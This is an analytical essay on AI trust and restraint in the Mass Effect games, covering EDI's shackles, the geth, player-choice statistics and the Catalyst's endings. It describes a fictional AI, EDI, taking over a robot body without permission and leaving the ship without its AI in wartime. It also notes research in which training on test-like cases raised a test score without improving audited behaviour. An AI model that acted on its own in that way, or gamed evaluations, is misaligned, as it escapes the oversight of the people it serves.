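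The third game partly abandons what Young admired. Legion calls itself "I" at the end, and upgrades make every geth an individual, which brings the geth closer to the human model that Weekes wanted to avoid. These changes also make the happy ending easier to accept, because the geth have become more like organics by the time organics agree to live with them.

Other critics focus on the geth's personhood. And Philosophy's *Mass Effect, Personal Identity, and Genocide* (2015) holds that players are meant to assume that the geth are conscious, citing the question about souls and Legion's well-developed personality, and adds that EDI also acts like a person. A column on ITBusiness.ca uses the geth to argue that an AI which reaches a certain level of intelligence should count as a new form of life. If players are meant to assume that the geth are conscious, the games cannot also be evidence for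 it. They can still show what would follow from that assumption, which in the geth's case is that the quarians' safety measure becomes an attempted genocide.

### What players chose

BioWare has published figures on the Rannoch decision twice, and the results differ greatly. The 2013 figures cover the original release of the third game, and the 2021 figures cover *Legendary Edition*, a remaster of the trilogy.

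| Outcome at Rannoch | 2013 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 36% | 80% |
| Side with the geth | 37% | 11% |
| Side with the quarians | 27% | 8% or 9% |

The 2013 figures appear in Petitte's *Mass Effect 3 by the numbers*. For 2021, Kotaku's *Everyone Makes The Same Choices In Mass Effect, Apparently* gives the quarians' share as 8 per cent, and AIPT (2021) gives 9 per cent. The difference is probably due to rounding.

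The figures do not show that players came to trust machines more over those eight years. Peace is possible only if Legion is alive, which rules out anyone who started with the third game, and a remaster that contains all three games makes people much more likely to play them in order. Petitte also reports that nearly 65 per cent of players in 2013 preferred "Paragon" outcomes, the games' term for merciful and cooperative ones, so many of those who did not make peace may have wanted to but been unable to.

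TheGamer's *looking up mass effect choices on google is cheating* gives another reason for doubt. By 2021 the best outcomes were well known, and players could look up how to reach them. Kotaku notes that the data does not separate first-time players from people who had finished the trilogy a dozen times. The 80 per cent figure for peace may mostly reflect how many players knew peace was possible.

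The players who did take a side are more informative. About 58 per cent of them chose the geth in 2013, and between 55 and 58 per cent did in 2021, depending on which quarian figure is right. This small but steady majority let the quarians die to save the machines, even though Tali, a companion since the first game, is quarian. BioWare did not ask players for their reasons, and some may have wanted the stronger fleet or been curious.

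No comparable statistic exists for EDI, because the games never let players decide whether to free her. Players come to depend on her regardless. By the third game, the ban on AI has little effect aboard the Normandy, EDI can fight at Shepard's side, and players have had many hours with her in which to become attached. Someone who has relied on her that long has a good reason to trust her, but a player deciding in Joker's place, with the Collectors already on board, would not yet have had that reason.

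## Where the two views part

EDI behaves well both before and after most of her shackles come off, so people who favour restraint and people who favour trust can both cite her as an example. They disagree about why she behaves well and whether anyone could have known beforehand that she would.

### Did the shackles make EDI safe?

If the shackles had been holding back a dangerous machine, EDI's conduct should have got worse once Joker removed them. Instead, according to TV Tropes, she ignored many opportunities to betray Shepard. Any remaining blocks explain only a little of her loyalty, because they didn't stop her from threatening or killing humans. In the third game she fights Cerberus soldiers, who are human, and in the *Citadel* add-on she tells two people who have seized the Normandy, one of them a clone of Shepard, that she "will see you dead". At most, the blocks protected the crew,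 whom she had no apparent wish to hurt, and she could perhaps have removed them, since according to TV Tropes she can rewrite even her "morality protocols".

A better argument for the shackles is that they let the crew work with EDI before trusting her. She came aboard as an unknown machine among people who expected her to turn on them, and the limits gave her time to grow fond of them. On this view the shackles were a kind of probation, so the fact that she no longer needed them by the end doesn't count against them. But there is no unshackled EDI from the same period to compare her with. She might have made friends just as quickly without the shackles, or more quickly if Cerberus had not made her keep its secrets from the crew.

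Some limits might still have been useful afterwards. Liara T'Soni, a member of the crew, secretly becomes the Shadow Broker, a powerful dealer in information. If the player has not already found this out, EDI lets it slip to Shepard and then says "oops". Liara calls her a blabbermouth and stops telling her things. No harm comes of it, but the slip could have put a friend in danger even though EDI had no bad intentions.

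The same is true, on a larger scale, of how EDI gets a body. Early in the third game, the crew has the burnt remains of Eva Coré, a Cerberus robot that had posed as a human doctor. After a mission to a moon of Palaven, the turian home world, the Normandy's lights cut out for a moment and Joker reports that EDI is offline. Gamer Guides mentions a fire in the AI core. According to Shamus Young's *Mass Effect Retrospective 39* (2016), EDI was scanning the robot when it came to life and fought back. She won and downloaded herself into it. She then walks out of the smoke to meet Shepard. Her main hardware stays in the ship, and she runs the robot as a second body.

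EDI had not asked anyone. Shepard can object, and the Berkeley Historical Society's *Mass Effect 3 Walkthrough* lists the possible replies. "That was dangerous" and "Test it first" earn points for a merciful, cooperative Shepard, while "Nice going" and "We can do that" earn points for a ruthless one. The scoring therefore favours caution, but EDI joins the combat team whichever reply the player picks.

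Self-defence could justify EDI's fight with the robot, but she kept the body afterwards, when she had time to ask. The robot, Coré, may also have had a mind of her own. In a 2023 discussion on the games platform Steam, *Joker and EDI*, a player called Warlock complains that Coré was sentient in some way and that EDI took over a dead person's body. Another player, funkynutz, compares the takeover to moving a memory card from one phone to another. TV Tropes describes Coré as built to be completely loyal to the Illusive Man, without free will, which makes her sound closer to equipment than to a person. But if she was an AI in the games' sense, EDI destroyed one of the few other machine minds she had ever met, and nobody aboard seems troubled by it.

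The episode suggests that EDI needed limits against misjudgement more than against malice. She meant the crew no harm, yet she left a warship without its AI in the middle of a war, for a project she had told nobody about. A rule requiring her to ask first would have burdened her very little. The crew could still have trusted her under that rule, just as a captain can trust an engineer who has to ask before shutting down the reactor.

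### Was Joker right to free her?

EDI's loyalty does not settle whether Joker decided well, because he had to act on what he knew at the time. He knew that Cerberus had built her and did not trust her with the ship. He also knew that she had helped on mission after mission and had been annoying rather than sinister.

Joker probably did not know that EDI had grown out of the Moon VI, which had killed people. Cleaver2012 points out in *About EDI*, a thread on the publisher's forum, that players learn this only at Cerberus headquarters in the third game. If the blocks on EDI's databases covered her origins, the shackles kept Joker from learning the best reason to leave them on.

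Joker should have given little weight to EDI's urging, because a friendly AI trying to save the ship and a hostile one trying to take it would both have asked for freedom. Her help in getting him past the Collectors didn't show which kind she was either, since both would have needed him alive. A suspicious pilot might even have noticed that the AI asking for control had also installed the device that crippled the ship. Nothing in the story suggests that she did this on purpose, but Joker had no time to rule it out.

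Freeing EDI was a gamble, but the alternative justified it. If Joker refused, the Collectors would almost certainly take the ship, him and EDI, and nobody would be left to rescue the crew. If he freed her and she proved hostile, he would lose much the same things. That outcome might have been somewhat worse, because a hostile AI would then have had a working warship. But EDI could not have left the ship's hardware, so destroying the ship would have ended the danger. Joker could therefore have been right to free her even if he thought she would probably betray him.

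This argument supports freeing EDI only while the Collectors are aboard. Leaving her free once they have gone is a separate decision, which Shepard's crew never seems to debate. The crew did have better evidence by then, since she had just passed up her chance to desert. But a patient enemy might have done the same, and they had seen her unshackled for only an afternoon.

Cerberus probably made the worst decision earlier, when it failed to plan for giving EDI more access. It could have let her fly in a quiet part of space, with Joker ready to take back the controls, and learned something about her before anyone's life depended on her. A limit that people will have to lift in an emergency is a poor one if they have never practised lifting it. Someone who favours restraint can blame Cerberus for this lack of planning as readily as someone who favours trust.

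### Rewriting the heretics

Shackles limit what an AI can do without changing its aims. In the second game, Legion asks Shepard to consider the opposite method, changing the aims themselves. The heretics, the minority of geth who serve the Reapers, have made a virus that would convert all the other geth to their view. After Legion and Shepard set out to stop them, Legion finds that Shepard could instead use a virus to make the heretics agree with the majority. Legion leaves Shepard to choose between rewriting the heretics and destroying them, because the programs that make up Legion's mind cannot agree.

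Russ Hamer, a philosophy graduate student who wrote the And Philosophy essay, argues that rewriting the heretic geth is genocide. His argument assumes that the geth are conscious and have some right to live, and it depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Hamer thinks it is the continuity of consciousness, with personality, beliefs and memories as a central part, while some other philosophers think it is the body or the soul. The heretics were hostile enough to organics to leave their own people and go to war over it, and their belief is defensible, since most organics do want the geth gone. Hamer says that if this belief is removed by force, the individual who held it no longer exists.

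He thinks persuasion is different because someone who is persuaded chooses to change. By that standard, EDI's revision of her self-preservation code would be acceptable, because she chose it for her own reasons. The heretics' virus would be wrong for the same reason as Shepard's, since neither gives the geth a choice.

Hamer's conclusion is of limited use to a player because the other option is to kill the heretics. If both are genocide, Shepard cannot use the word to choose between them. Hamer admits that he would rather have his mind forcibly changed than die, though he would want to say goodbye to his loved ones first. By that standard, rewriting is the lesser wrong. He also grants that the heretics are at war, which softens the charge a little, but objects that the virus would also affect any who are not fighting. The same objection applies to destroying them.

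It is also doubtful that losing one belief, even a central one, always amounts to death. People leave religions and political movements they were devoted to, and their friends usually still see them as the same people. Forcing such a change on someone injures them, perhaps terribly, but it does not obviously turn them into a different person. Hamer calls his view an intuition and expects some philosophers not to share it.

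EDI's history is a test case. Cerberus rebuilt the Moon VI into an AI that, according to TV Tropes, bears Shepard no malice for destroying its earlier form. If the rebuilding changed what the machine wanted, it worked far better than any shackle could have. On Hamer's account, though, Cerberus may have ended one mind and started another, and the games leave this unresolved.

Shackles leave a mind intact, an advantage over rewriting that their critics tend to overlook. The shackled mind can still object, and the people who imposed the shackles can still find out that they were wrong. Joker could undo EDI's shackles in a few minutes. Nobody could ask a rewritten heretic whether it had been right, because it would now agree with whoever rewrote it. However, a shackled enemy remains an enemy and somebody has to guard it forever, which makes rewriting tempting to anyone who, like the heretics,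 is sure of their own values.

Hamer links the games' ban on AI to the fears of Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and developers of real AI face a version of the choice between restraint and trust. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its AI model, Claude, should think and act. It relies mainly on good values and judgement, with a short list of things Claude must never do. But it also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude is confident that it is right, because imperfect training may have given it bad values that nobody has noticed. The constitution therefore combines the two positions. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested ways of teaching good values to older Claude models. Practice at advising people on ethical dilemmas cut a model's own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas almost to zero. Training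 a model on cases like those in the test raised its score on that test but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits. By the constitution's standard, EDI was right to tell Shepard that she was changing her own code, but wrong to take a body first and explain later.

### Does the ending refute the case for trust?

At the end of *Mass Effect 3*, the Catalyst defends the harvests to Shepard by claiming that "the created will always rebel against their creators", and that such rebellions would eventually destroy all organic life. Shepard has brought the Crucible, a device that generations of organics designed to stop the Reapers, and can use it in one of three ways. The transcript of this scene follows the *Extended Cut*, a free expansion that BioWare released in June 2012 after players protested against the original ending.

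- **Destroy** kills the Reapers and every other synthetic, including EDI and the geth. The Catalyst warns that the peace "won't last", because the survivors' children will build new machines.
- **Control** kills Shepard's body but preserves Shepard's thoughts and memories, which take over the direction of the Reapers.
- **Synthesis** spreads Shepard's energy through the galaxy and merges organic and synthetic life into a new form, which the Catalyst calls the ideal solution.

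In the *Extended Cut*, Shepard can also refuse all three, and then the Reapers win. No option lets organics and machines stay as they are and risk living together, although a player who made peace at Rannoch has just watched them do so.

In *Mass Effect Retrospective 49* (2016), Young attacks the Catalyst's premise. The geth left everyone alone for centuries and became hostile only when the Reapers arrived. EDI, despite bad parts and bad makers, repeatedly risked her life for her friends. As far as he can see, the only machines that threaten organics are the Reapers, which are supposed to protect organics from machines. He anticipates the reply that the geth may be an exception and that a machine genocide will come sooner or later, but he says an ending that depends on this requires players to ignore what the story has shown them.

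He overstates the case a little. The geth killed most of the quarians before they let the rest go, and the AI on the Citadel armed a bomb without a Reaper making it do so. EDI is also an awkward example for him because she did rebel against her creators, which fits the Catalyst's first claim. She contradicts only its second claim, that such rebellions lead to the destruction of organic life, since she rebelled to protect it.

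The best reply on the Catalyst's behalf is that if people go on building AIs for millions of years, a single one with enough power and the wrong aims could end organic life, even if many before it were like EDI. Mistwraithe, a commenter on Young's essay, makes roughly this case, arguing that some short-sighted group will sooner or later build a violent AI and give it the means to make more machines. Mistwraithe also thinks the games should have shown a machine wiping out a civilisation. The Leviathans do describe such cases, but only in an add-on, and players have to take their word for it.

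This reply shows that the Catalyst's claim could be true, but not that it is likely. The Reapers return every 50,000 years, so no civilisation since the first harvest has been able to show whether it could live with its machines for longer than that. The Catalyst can cite its early failures as a peacemaker, but since then it has destroyed the evidence that might have proved it wrong. Even if a lethal machine is bound to appear eventually, that is a reason to watch for it and perhaps to keep allies like EDI who could fight it, but hardly a reason to kill her.

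The Destroy ending kills EDI and the geth along with the Reapers, because the Crucible "will not discriminate". It is also the only ending in which Shepard can survive. In the *Extended Cut*, EDI's name appears among the crew's on the Normandy's memorial wall. She had told Shepard that she would rather stop functioning than help the Reapers, so she might have accepted her death. But Shepard has no chance to ask her, and the geth had never said anything similar.

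Katherine Cross objects to all three choices on moral grounds in her 2020 Uncanny Magazine essay, *Trash Fantasias, or Why Mass Effect 3's Ending Was Bad Actually*. She borrows her partner's description of the ending as "choose-your-colour genocide", which refers to the red, blue and green of the three options. Destroy exterminates EDI and the geth. Control in effect enslaves the Reapers. Synthesis remakes the body of every living being. Cross would quite like to be a cyborg herself, but she expects that billions of people would have profound objections. The Catalyst's own words support her objection to Synthesis. It says earlier attempts failed because synthesis cannot be forced, but then invites one person to force it on everybody.

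Cross once defended the ending, and she reports its best defence, by the critic Kenneth Shepard. He argues that a crisis on this scale has no solution without a cost, and that the series is about living with one's choices. Chris Hepler, one of the game's writers, has likewise said the team meant each option to have a flaw. Cross answers that the series had taught players to expect the opposite by letting them stop wars and save whole peoples if they tried hard enough. She also sees no humility in an ending that gives one hero power over every species and never makes the hero face the horror of using it.

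A hard choice can be good drama, and Kenneth Shepard is right that players were not entitled to a painless one. But his defence does not address the question of trust. The lack of a good choice does not show whether the Catalyst is right about machines, and the choice that takes its warning most literally kills the machines that had given the least cause for it.

### The writers' hand

Young and Cross both appeal to what the games have shown, but the games' writers decided what that would be. They made EDI good, so Joker's gamble in freeing her succeeds every time someone plays the scene, and a million playthroughs are still only one case. The story can show that a machine might ask for its freedom and deserve it, which is useful to anyone who finds the idea absurd, but it cannot show how often this would happen. Even EDI's jokes about ruling humanity depend on the writers' decision, since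 they are funny only to an audience that already feels safe with her.

Some critics think the third game made things too easy for EDI. Young considers her new body, which has built-in high heels, obvious fan service and far from the first game's seriousness about the taboos and rules around AI. On the Citadel, where officers once shot the last known AIs, the attention she mentions is a few sexual propositions. Young still enjoys her romance with Joker, though he thinks it badly undercuts the Catalyst's argument. A critic at Kotaku calls her one of the most sharply written characters in the series but feels that much of her story in the third game was "reverse-engineered" to provide that romance. This matters for the case for trust, because it is easy to free a machine that the writers designed to be loved.

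Players in the Steam discussion make a similar complaint. One says that the writers avoided the consequences of EDI's personhood, and finds it uncomfortable that Joker talks about sex while EDI, who is emotionally very young, talks about feelings. Others defend the pair, saying that EDI is clever, funny and growing as a person. Warlock wanted the new body to cause trouble, with Cerberus using it against the crew or Coré surviving inside it and slowly taking EDI over. Failing that, EDI could have asked Shepard to help her build her own body. Any of these would have made players think harder about what they were accepting, but none would have been better evidence about machines, because the writers would have chosen those outcomes too.
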